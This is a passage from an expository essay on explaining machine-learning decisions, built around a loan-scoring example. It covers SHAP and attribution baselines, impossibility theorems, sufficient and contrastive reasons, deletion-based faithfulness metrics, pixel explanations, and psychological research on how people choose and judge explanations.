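| Steady income and long credit history, but high debt | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of all eight inputs | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

Every row passes the test, but the credit for debt ranges from 0 to 3 points depending on the baseline. Debt gets no credit when the baseline applicant also has low debt, because a feature that matches its baseline value has no change to account for. For the same reason, an all-black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even if the object in the picture is black.

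Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, so that the contributions can be read as shares of the output without reference to the baseline. A black image is a reasonable choice for this. It is harder to define a blank loan applicant, because having no steady income is also information. A rejected applicant may care most about how they compare with people who got a loan, and *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a version of the Shapley value that uses a distribution of counterfactual inputs as its baseline.

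An average baseline also raises the problem of how to treat features that go together. In the earlier example, having a savings account goes with low debt, but the lender's formula ignores savings. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the expected output given the features known so far. Learning about the savings account then reveals as much as learning about the debt, so each gets about 0.58 points, with 1 for income and 0.83 for credit history. The usual software instead replaces missing features with values drawn independently of the known ones, which gives savings 0 and debt 1.25, though the points sum to 3 under both methods.

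Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, deliberately credit features that are informative in this way. Their method scores a feature by how much knowing its value should change one's forecast of the model's output. For a 30-year-old patient in a diabetes data set, it gave age a negative contribution to the predicted risk, while SHAP gave it a positive one. Users see the same kind of chart from both methods, with nothing in it to show that the scores measure different things.

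*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) says that every attribution depends on such choices. It proposes that researchers who publish attributions report the baseline, how they treated absent features, and their other assumptions. This would help a specialist more than the applicant, who would still have to work out what follows from those assumptions.

### Listing the interactions

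One repair is to list joint effects separately instead of dividing them among individual features. With the all-absent baseline, the list becomes income 2, debt 1, credit history 0, and debt together with credit history 2. It still sums to 5, and it now gives the correct score for all eight inputs because it is the lender's formula written out term by term. Without low debt, for example, the applicant loses the 1 point for debt and the 2 joint points, which matches the actual drop of 3.

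Listing the contributions of groups of features as well as single ones makes the explanation longer. Thirty features have 30 separate contributions and form 435 pairs. With groups of every size and the baseline score included, a full list for yes/no features is as long as the table of all possible inputs. Many entries may be zero, as most are for the loan model, but this isn't guaranteed in a complicated model. Stopping at pairs keeps the list manageable, but any effect that needs three features at once then has to be included in entries where it doesn't belong.

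### An impossibility theorem

Problems can arise even without interactions. Suppose two lenders score people on income alone, this time as an amount. Lender X gives 1 point for every £10,000. Lender Y gives 2 points for every £10,000 up to £30,000, then subtracts 2 points for every £10,000 above that. With both lenders, a person who earns £40,000 scores 4 and a person with no income scores 0. Because income is the only feature, any method that satisfies attribution completeness must give it 4 points in each case. Yet a small raise would increase the person's score at Lender X and reduce it at Lender Y.

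Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this is a general problem for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a weighted sum of simpler models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The result covers any rule that uses the attributions to answer a yes/no question about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a feature raises the output. In the worst case, the rule's success rate on models where the answer is yes and its success rate on models where the answer is no sum to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. For the two lenders, a rule that takes a positive contribution to mean "a raise would help" is right about Lender X and wrong about Lender Y, and the opposite rule is right only about Y.

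The theorem assumes that the features vary continuously and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy. A model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour further away, where the baseline lies, so a modeller can change the distant part of the function to give the contributions any values. The theorem does not cover the loan model, whose features are yes/no, so that example needed an interaction between features to make the attributions misleading.

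Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to some of the main uses people have for attributions:

- **Local behaviour.** Would a small change in a feature raise or lower the output?
- **Recourse.** What could a rejected applicant change in order to get the loan?
- **Spurious features.** Does the model depend on something it should ignore? Lender Y gives a person on £60,000 a score of 0, so income contributes 0, exactly as it would with a lender who ignored income altogether.

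The plain gradient fails the test of adding up but describes local behaviour better. It is +1 point per £10,000 at Lender X and −2 at Lender Y, which shows whether a small raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question concretely and then running the model on changed inputs, which they say can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. The applicant worried about debt needs one extra run of the lender's model, with B set to 0.

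### What completeness can still be good for

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about most models in use. A defender of attribution completeness can add that it was never meant to answer questions about small changes. Integrated gradients, for example, accounts exactly for the difference between an output and a baseline output. This defence is reasonable for an insurer explaining why one premium is £200 above the average, but weaker for a lender whose customers will read "income: 4" as advice to earn more.

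Attributions are also reliable for additive models, which are sums of terms with one feature each, though these models need explaining least. If the loan formula had no 2BC term, each feature's contribution from the all-absent baseline would match the effect of losing that feature. Similarly, Kůr and colleagues found that concept contributions sum exactly to the output computed from the rebuilt activations if that output is a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant.

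Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make a general argument of this kind in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of functions the model could be, given its output for one input. An explanation removes the functions that would have received a different explanation. They call it informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. The loan attributions remove 3A + B + C, which would have given income 3 points, but Günther and colleagues prove that removing some functions often isn't enough. For example, SHAP is informative about decision trees of small depth but not about decision trees in general.

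They also found that a provider can make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. In 2026, several of the same researchers proposed explanation cards that apply this idea. For the heart disease model, a card shows the SHAP values of similar patients, along with the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk from altering any of their ages. If the gap between the two is narrow, the doctor can use the SHAP plot to judge what a change in age would do. A wide gap is a warning not to. The contributions sum to the output with or without the card, so attribution completeness doesn't require the information that makes the explanation useful to the doctor.

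*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops the requirement that attributions add up to the output, calling it overly restrictive and showing that it leads to a contradiction when imposed without a baseline. The paper keeps linearity. It starts with very simple functions whose attributions seem beyond dispute, then adds these attributions up to get those for the full model. Because the total no longer has to match the output exactly, it can't be used as an easy check that nothing is missing.

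An explanation that is faithful to one model may not hold after the model is retrained. If income and savings rise and fall together, one model may rely on income and an equally accurate one on savings, so a ranking of features that is true of one model will be false of the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not whether the attributions add up to the output. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many models, which treats correlated features evenly but no longer shows which of them comes first. This may be the wrong choice for a loan applicant, since only one of those models was used to decide on the loan.

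## Is an explanation complete when it names enough to guarantee the output?

A successful applicant who learns that credit history contributed 1 of the 5 points still doesn't know whether they would lose the loan if the lender found a mistake in that history. They would know if the lender told them, "You have a steady income and low debt, and we approve everyone who has both." This kind of explanation names enough of the applicant's features to guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the others.

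A sufficient reason is a smallest set of this kind. Write f for the model's decision, v for the applicant's features and S for a set of features. S is sufficient if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x that matches v on the features in S

and it is a sufficient reason if removing any feature from S would break the guarantee. "Smallest" therefore means that nothing in the set is superfluous, though another sufficient reason may be shorter. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) credits the idea to Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) and to Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019). It has several names in the literature, including abductive explanation and prime-implicant explanation. "Prime implicant" is the logicians' term for a minimal condition that entails a formula.

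The applicant with all three features has two sufficient reasons, {A, B} and {B, C}. A steady income and low debt guarantee a score of at least 3 with or without a long credit history, and low debt and a long credit history do the same with or without a steady income. The pair {A, C} is not sufficient because a person with those two features but high debt would score only 2.

### What could reverse the decision

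The counterpart of a sufficient reason is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision while everything else stays the same. The applicant also has two of these, {B} and {A, C}. Low debt is the only feature whose loss reverses the decision by itself. Losing both the income and the credit history also reverses it, because the score falls to 1.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that one can calculate the list of sufficient reasons from the list of contrastive explanations, or the other way around. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

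To see why, suppose a set of features contains neither A nor C. Income and credit history are then both free to change, and changing them can lose the loan, so the set can't guarantee approval. A guarantee must therefore include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Here it needs B, from {B}, and either A or C, from {A, C}, so the sufficient reasons are {A, B} and {B, C}. Conversely, every contrastive explanation includes at least one feature from each sufficient reason. B is in both sufficient reasons, so {B} meets this condition, and {A, C} meets it because A is in one and C is in the other.

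A feature that can reverse the decision by itself, such as low debt, therefore belongs to every sufficient reason. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation, so the two lists contain the same features overall. This relation applies only to the question "why not some other decision?" If the lender could also refer an application to a loan officer, finding the smallest change that leads specifically to a refusal would require a separate calculation.

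### One reason or all of them?

Naming only {A, B} can mislead an applicant, even though {A, B} guarantees approval and could be called complete for that reason. An applicant who reads "because of your income and low debt" may well conclude that losing the income would mean losing the loan, but the loan would still be approved because {B, C} would still hold. The full list of sufficient reasons prevents this mistake, because a feature missing from at least one of them can change alone without reversing the decision.

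For this applicant, the two reasons in the full list cover exactly the three inputs that the lender approves, so a reader can predict all eight decisions from them. This works only because the applicant has all three features. For somebody with low debt and a long credit history but no steady income, the full list contains just one sufficient reason, {B, C}. It doesn't show that a steady income could make up for a short credit history. A full list of sufficient reasons is therefore complete for one decision but can leave out much of the lender's policy.

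The definition also leaves out the scoring. The false proxy 2A + 3B + 2C − 2 makes the same decisions as the lender's formula, so it has the same sufficient reasons. But the definition correctly handles the savings account that everybody with low debt happens to have. It lets savings and debt vary separately, and the lender's formula ignores savings, so no sufficient reason includes them.

### What the guarantee costs

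A simple program can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn, leaving it out if the rest still guarantee the decision. The lender's program gives the applicant {B, C} if it tries dropping income first and {A, B} if it tries dropping credit history first. The order is arbitrary, so the reason the applicant receives is arbitrary too.

Each attempt also requires checking every combination of values for the dropped features. With thirty yes/no features, that can mean hundreds of millions of inputs, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out when such a shortcut exists for three types of yes/no model: decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold; and multilayer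 perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Do any k features or fewer guarantee it? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features reverse it? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs does the model accept? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

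"Easy" means the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. For all the other entries, no known method stays within polynomial growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Barceló and colleagues propose calling one type of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it, though they don't claim this is the right notion of interpretability.

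Worst cases may be rare. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient reason and contrastive explanation for each person or item in six data sets, using models made of 50 small decision trees per class. This took between a tenth of a second and 17 seconds per case on average. The length of the lists was sometimes a bigger problem than the time. In the German credit data, an average case had 59 sufficient reasons and 67 contrastive explanations. An applicant is unlikely to read 59 reasons, but a lender who picks one has to choose arbitrarily, as with {A, B} and {B, C}. Contrastive explanations tended to be shorter, and many had only one feature, so Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer them.

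A single reason can also be too long to read. In the odd-or-even model used earlier to test sets of concepts, changing any one input reverses the output, so the only sufficient reason is the entire input.

The definition also covers inputs that never occur. Suppose everybody with a steady income and a long credit history also has low debt. {A, C} would then guarantee approval among real applicants, yet it does not meet the definition, because an imaginary applicant could have both features and high debt. One could restrict the guarantee to realistic inputs, but {A, C} omits low debt, which every approval depends on, and the guarantee would fail as soon as one such person with high debt applied. I would not call either version wrong, since one is about all possible inputs and the other is about realistic ones.

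Large neural networks remain the hardest case. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports practical methods for decision trees and several other types of model, but says scale is still an issue for neural networks. The hitting-set relation can reduce the work. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), collecting contrastive explanations and computing a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a smallest sufficient reason directly. Computing the hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can handle it in practice.

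*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language in which users specify the kind of explanation they want, such as a shortest sufficient reason. A general-purpose logic solver then finds the explanation, and the number of calls to the solver grows only polynomially. This result assumes that checking a guarantee is easy, as it is for decision trees and certain logic circuits, so it doesn't extend to neural networks in general.

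### Settling for a high probability

A less demanding standard requires the named features to produce the same decision for most inputs that share them, say 95%, instead of all. The rule about low debt has a precision of 75%, so {B} would be enough at a 75% threshold, and the explanation would name one feature instead of two. Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, searches for features that almost always preserve the prediction across altered copies of the input.

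The relaxed standard can be harder to verify exactly than the strict one. Checking a guarantee is easy for a perceptron, but computing the exact share requires counting the inputs that the model accepts, which is #P-complete. A program can instead estimate the share from a random sample. Like a fidelity figure, the share depends on how common each input is. Barceló and colleagues treat the other features as independent, with "yes" and "no" equally likely.

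### Deleting words

Researchers who study language models use a cheaper test that needs only two altered inputs. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven data sets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, for instance the phrases that make a film review positive. They call such passages rationales. To test whether a model relied on a rationale r in a text x, they compare the probability m that it gives to its original answer before and after a deletion:

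comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed. Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the rationale, so a lower score is better. If a method gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to measure comprehensiveness, keep only those words to measure sufficiency, and average the results for each.

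For the loan model, we can use the score in place of the probability and set absent features to 0.

| Features named | Score with only these | Sufficiency gap | Score without these | Comprehensiveness | Guarantee approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| B, C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| A, C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | no |
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | yes |

{A, B} has the highest possible comprehensiveness, as if it left nothing out, and only the sufficiency gap shows the 2 points that depend on credit history. {A, C} scores higher than {B, C} on comprehensiveness even though {A, C} doesn't guarantee the loan, because the scores measure how far the output moves, not whether the decision is guaranteed.

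In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on film reviews, LIME's word scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention weights (the weights a network gives to words when it combines them) and 0.06 for random scores. But the attention weights agreed better with the passages people had marked. A rationale can look right to people without being what the model relied on most. DeYoung and colleagues present the two scores as a starting point and say it is an open question how best to measure faithfulness.

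### Do deletions test the model or confuse it?

A film review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the usual objection is that a fall in confidence could come from the strangeness of the input instead of the loss of information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this version of the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a given trained model: someone replaced the words and the prediction changed.

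They think the main problem is that such explanations don't tell people what they expect to hear, which is what the model learned from its data. Training doesn't settle how a model responds to kinds of input that weren't in its training data, so those responses depend heavily on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher explains its outputs by replacing the word with a placeholder for missing text. Every explanation then relies on the model's response to the placeholder, but the model has learned nothing about the placeholder.

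Their remedy is to include inputs with most of the words removed in the training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. On one set of yes/no questions, the best explanations from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for the retrained ones, so much of the higher score seems to reflect how ordinary models react to unfamiliar inputs. The remedy is less useful to someone who has to explain a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

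*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes a gentler form of deletion that doesn't change the model. It removes part of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to the word's importance score, instead of the whole word. This makes the altered input less strange, though it is still artificial.

Unfamiliar inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a procedure to a model, including a detector for the kinds of input the evaluation uses. On one data set, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's performance on its actual task. A high score is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a developer who wants one.

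The loan table contains no strange inputs, since applicants without a steady income are ordinary. But, as with the all-absent baseline, setting income to 0 isn't the same as withholding it.

### Complete explanations of pictures

With pictures, researchers cover pixels instead of deleting words. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define several sets of pixels:

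- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set that receives the original label when all other pixels are covered.
- A necessary, or contrastive, explanation is a minimal set whose covering changes the label.
- A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.
- A 1-complete explanation is a complete explanation that also has the same confidence as the whole picture. Kelly and Chockler call the pixels added to match the confidence adjustment pixels.

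By these definitions, {A, B} and {B, C} are each complete explanations of the loan approval. Either pair is enough for approval when the remaining feature is 0, and the lender declines the loan if both features in the pair are 0. So a prediction can have more than one complete explanation in this sense. If we treat the score as the model's confidence, only {A, B, C} is 1-complete.

Kelly and Chockler prove that their sufficient explanation becomes a sufficient reason if the label must stay the same however the other pixels are filled in. Hiding those pixels behind a single plain covering is a weaker test. In one picture of a ladybug, a small patch was enough for the label "ladybug", but uncovering at most 20 more pixels changed the label to a young newt. In the loan model, however, gaining a good feature never lowers the score, so setting the features outside the explanation to 0 is a fair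 test of the guarantee.

Finding any of these sets exactly is co-NP-complete, so Kelly and Chockler use an approximate method that ranks pixels by estimated influence and adds them in that order until the conditions hold. Across three networks and three collections of pictures, sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the picture on average, and 1-complete explanations about 53%. These figures may overstate the true minimum because the method is approximate, and they depend on the choice to cover pixels with zeros. The method took about 6 seconds per picture on ResNet50, much faster than methods that give guarantees over all inputs have managed on networks of that size.

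Pixels beyond those sufficient for a label can change the network's confidence in it. In one example, a network correctly labelled a picture of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny patch was sufficient for the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. The complete explanation raised this to 0.76, and covering its pixels changed the label to toilet seat. Matching the original 0.6 exactly took 82% of the picture, including pixels that lowered the confidence.

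The colour of the covering matters too. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) used four different coverings to explain one picture of an ibex. They got four sets of pixels that the network labelled "ibex", but none included any part of the animal. They propose leaving the picture unchanged and switching off the parts of the network that respond to the unwanted pixels, which produced an explanation that did overlap the ibex. But the method needs access to the network's internals, works only for one family of image networks, and can let some information through at the edges of the region it switches off. When they pasted their explanations onto other photographs, the network gave the original label only about 20% of the time at the strictest confidence setting.

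A minimal set of pixels may look like scattered dots even when it is correct, and Kelly and Chockler don't claim that their explanations are easier to understand than others. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the definitions to concepts that people recognise instead of pixels. It looks for a minimal set of concepts that is enough for the network's label, and for concepts whose erasure would change the label.

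## Do people want to be told every cause?

A sufficient reason depends only on the model and the applicant's features, so it stays the same whoever asks and whatever they want to know. People don't explain things to each other this way, according to Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He did the survey because most researchers designing explanations for AI systems relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thinks the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

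He draws four main findings from this literature:

- People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the thing that happened.
- They expect one or two causes out of a possibly enormous number, and predictable biases affect which ones they choose.
- A cause satisfies them more than a probability does.
- Explaining is a social act, in which the explainer adjusts the explanation to what the other person seems to believe.

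A probability alone may not satisfy someone who asks why something happened. Miller's example is a student who scored 50% on an exam and asks why. "Most students scored around 50%" won't satisfy the student. A reason why most students did so would be better, and a reason for this student's own mark would be better still. Similarly, "we approve 80% of applicants like you" describes an applicant's chances without explaining the decision.

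### Finding causes and explaining them

Miller follows the psychologist Denis Hilton in dividing explanation into two stages. The explainer first works out what caused the event, which Miller calls causal attribution, and then tells another person some of those causes to fill a gap in their knowledge. Showing someone a causal chain completes only the attribution, although they may be able to build an explanation from it. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) mentions LIME as an example of work on attribution.

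Whether a full list of causes counts as an explanation is partly a matter of wording, since one could call it a long-winded explanation. Whatever we call the list, we still need to explain how people choose among the causes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones, who dies in a car accident. Hilton's diagram of the story has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident, but people who explain the accident mention only a few.

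An explainer can leave out a cause and still agree that it helped bring about the event. Hilton calls this backgrounding when the cause is left out because it isn't relevant to the question. He distinguishes it from discounting, which is dismissing a possible cause because another one seems more likely to be responsible.

### Fact and foil

The question a person asks rules out many causes. A journalist is said to have asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks instead of other places, but not why he robbed anything.

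Miller takes his terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who called the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

Under Lipton's difference condition, a good explanation of why P happened rather than Q needs a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Lewis had proposed something similar. He said he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash University had invited him. Lewis counts this as an explanation because the invitation presumably wouldn't have been part of the history of a visit to Oxford. Lipton requires an actual difference, so on his account it also matters whether Oxford had invited Lewis.

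The philosopher Germund Hesslow offered a more exact test. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen, dry hay and the lack of sprinklers were also causes. Hesslow compares the barn with other barns, and accepts a cause as an adequate explanation if

1. the other barns would also have burned if the cause had been present there, and
2. this barn would not have burned without it.

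The cigarette meets both conditions. Oxygen meets only the second, because the other barns contain oxygen and are still standing.

Not everyone accepts that contrastive questions are special. The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why did P happen and Q not happen?" Lipton replied that answering this would take full accounts of both P and not-Q, which is more than the questioner wants. Others doubt that every question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people who are merely curious may ask about a plain fact, and that the answer should then follow an unbroken causal chain. They associate contrastive questions with surprise, when a person expected something else.

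Most of this work concerns explanations between people, but Miller also cites evidence from software. Lim and Dey found that people using applications that respond to their circumstances often asked "Why not...?" questions, and Haynes and colleagues found that users of a virtual pilot wanted information about contrast cases.

### Complete for one question

If the successful loan applicant, who has all three features, asks why the lender approved them and refused another applicant, the answer depends on who that other applicant is.

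| What the refused applicant has | What only the successful applicant has | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Income and credit history | Low debt | Low debt |
| Income only | Low debt and credit history | Low debt |
| Credit history only | Income and low debt | Low debt |
| Low debt only | Income and credit history | Income or credit history, since either would have been enough |
| None of the three | All three | Low debt, together with income or credit history |

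In the first row, "low debt" is the whole answer. The refused applicant would have scored 5 with low debt, and the successful one would have scored 2 without it. Both applicants have a steady income, so a loan officer could answer the question fully without knowing how many points it earns.

A difference between two people doesn't always explain why they received different decisions. The refused applicant in the second row also lacks a long credit history, but having one would have left their score at 2.

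The fourth row is harder. The person with only low debt scored 1, and either a steady income or a long credit history would have raised the score to 3. But the successful applicant could have lost either one and still got the loan, so only the two together pass Hesslow's test. The best answer is that the successful applicant has both, the other person has neither, and either one would have been enough.

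Lipton argued that contrastive questions are often easier to answer because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the cases. Miller concluded that someone can give a complete explanation without knowing all the causes of the fact. But such an explanation is complete only for the question it answers. "Low debt" fully explains the contrast with the person in the first row, yet the lender refused the person in the fourth row, who also had low debt.

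The lender's model also shows why the foil needs to be specific. It has only two outputs, so "why approved rather than declined?" means "why P rather than not-P?" Lipton argued that answering this requires all the causes of P. Miller therefore distinguishes a question about an imagined alternative from a question about two real cases with different outcomes. The table answers the second type of question, which is also the type an applicant asks when they want to know why the lender refused them last year and approved them this year.

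### Choosing among the differences

When several causes could answer a question, people tend to choose an abnormal one. If asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they prefer "because of faulty seals" to "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere". Oxygen is present at every launch, but most shuttles don't have faulty seals. People choose the seals even though the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals were only a likely one.

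Kahneman and Tversky found the same tendency using a story about a Mr Jones. In one version he took an unusual route home, and in the other he took his normal route but left early. They asked people to imagine being in his family and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People who read about the unusual route were more likely to change the route, and those who read about the early departure were more likely to change the time.

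People also tend to favour deliberate actions as explanations. If somebody dies from poison in a meal, we explain the death by the poison until we learn that someone put it there on purpose, and then we explain it by that person's action. In experiments by Hilton and colleagues, people rated deliberate human actions as better explanations of an accident than unintentional ones, and unintentional actions as better than natural events.

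Necessity is another criterion. Lipton imagines beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. For a beetle with one of these mutations, he argues, the temperature is a better explanation than the mutation, because the other mutation would also have produced long wings. In the loan decision, low debt is like the temperature, and income and credit history are like the two mutations.

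Chockler and Halpern measure how necessary a cause is by its degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Low debt gets 1 because losing it alone reverses the decision. Income and credit history each get ½ because the decision depends on either one only once the other is gone. To test the measure, Gerstenberg and Lagnado had teams count triangles in pictures and then rate each player's responsibility for the result. A modified version of the measure predicted the ratings better than a simple counterfactual test or the size of each player's mistake did.

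These criteria describe which causes people choose, but they don't show that people choose well. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine being in the family of the other driver, a teenager on drugs, those people more often pictured the teenager acting differently. The causes of the accident were the same from either point of view.

### What the other person already knows

Hilton argues that explanations follow the rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. Grice's maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more, and his maxim of relation is to be relevant. An explainer who follows these two maxims leaves out causes that the other person already knows.

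Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Participants explained the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They chose causes they believed the partner didn't know, so the explanation of the same assault changed with the listener.

Halpern and Pearl make this idea precise. They begin with a definition of an actual cause, which Miller summarises in three conditions:

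1. The event and its cause both really occurred.
2. The event would not have occurred if the cause had taken some other value.
3. The cause contains nothing irrelevant.

By this informal version, the causes of the loan approval are low debt, and income together with credit history.

Halpern and Pearl then consider every situation that the explainee thinks possible. An explanation supplies facts that rule out enough of these situations for the explainee to identify the cause. Suppose a loan officer knows the formula and has seen the applicant's income and credit history, but not the debt. "Low debt" explains the approval to this officer. The applicant already knows about the debt but has never seen the formula, so the same words may explain nothing. A statement about the model, such as "we never lend to people with high debt", would be more useful to the applicant. Halpern and Pearl's account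 allows for this, since an explanation can describe the causal model as well as the facts of the case.

They also measure the explanatory power of a partial explanation by how much it raises the probability the recipient assigns to the event. If someone knows the formula but none of the applicant's features, and considers all eight possible inputs equally likely, the probability of approval is 3/8. Learning that the debt is low raises it to 3/4, while learning either of the other features raises it only to 1/2. But for someone who already knows that the debt is low, mentioning it adds nothing, and learning either of the other features raises the probability from 3/4 to 1. The ranking of the three features reverses, although the model and the applicant are the same.

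Extra information can also weaken the effect of the information that matters. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some people also received irrelevant facts about him. Compared with people who knew only the hours, they predicted higher grades when David studied for 3 hours and lower grades when he studied for 31. In a later experiment, this effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random, which suggests that people usually assume whatever they hear is relevant. Miller infers that minor causes could distract people from important ones in the same way. The evidence for this is indirect, because minor causes, unlike the irrelevant facts about David, do affect the outcome.

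### How many causes do people prefer?

Read and Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who had gained weight, felt tired and suffered from nausea. One explanation gave each symptom its own cause: she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which accounts for all three symptoms.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo noticed that people might prefer the simpler explanation because they judge it more probable. If all four conditions are equally common, having three of them at once is much less likely than having one. In a similar experiment, she told some participants how common each disease was, so that they could work out that the combination was more likely than the single cause. They still tended to choose the simpler explanation, although less strongly, and chose the combination only when it was much more likely.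 The preference weakened again when Lombrozo stated the combined probability outright.

In both experiments, people have to diagnose an unknown cause. Miller points out that a system explaining its own decision doesn't have to infer the causes, because it already has access to them. A preference for simple diagnoses therefore doesn't show that people want short explanations of a model's output.

People often prefer more causes when they judge an explanation they are given. Zemla and colleagues collected everyday explanations from a website about how things work, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and Wikipedia. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable agency* that longer explanations and those with more causal mechanisms got higher ratings in this research. Zemla and colleagues also found that people tended to rate explanations lower the more incomplete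 they seemed (a correlation of −0.65). One proposed reason is that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable, which is close to the demand for a guarantee. Explanations also got higher ratings if their writers seemed more expert, and long explanations may appeal to people partly for that reason.

*How people detect incomplete explanations* gives more direct evidence about completeness. In the first experiment, 51 people imagined they were teachers and rated students' explanations from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). The explanations were about invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The second experiment, with 50 people, left out explanations with only one causal link.

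| Structure of the explanation | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | not included |

People rated the longer chain as more complete than "A causes C", even though both begin and end with the same events. The researchers' theory of mental models had predicted that both would seem complete. With the single-link explanations included, the difference between chains and other structures was too small to be reliable. Even the longer chains scored only a little above the middle of the completeness scale.

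Blom, Miller and colleagues studied explanations from an automated reasoning system that draws conclusions such as "this ship is fishing illegally" or "a blizzard is likely". They wrote three rules for shortening its reasoning by removing trivial logical steps, the general principles that connect facts to a conclusion, and background knowledge. They analysed ratings from 111 online participants, who each compared six pairs of shorter and longer explanations.

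In all nine types of comparison, participants rated the longer version as more complete on average. For example, restoring the general principles to the shortest explanations raised the average rating from 4.51 to 6.15 out of 7. Participants said these principles helped them see how the facts led to the conclusion. An explanation for the lender's applicant may therefore need the rule about high debt as well as the fact that the applicant's debt is low.

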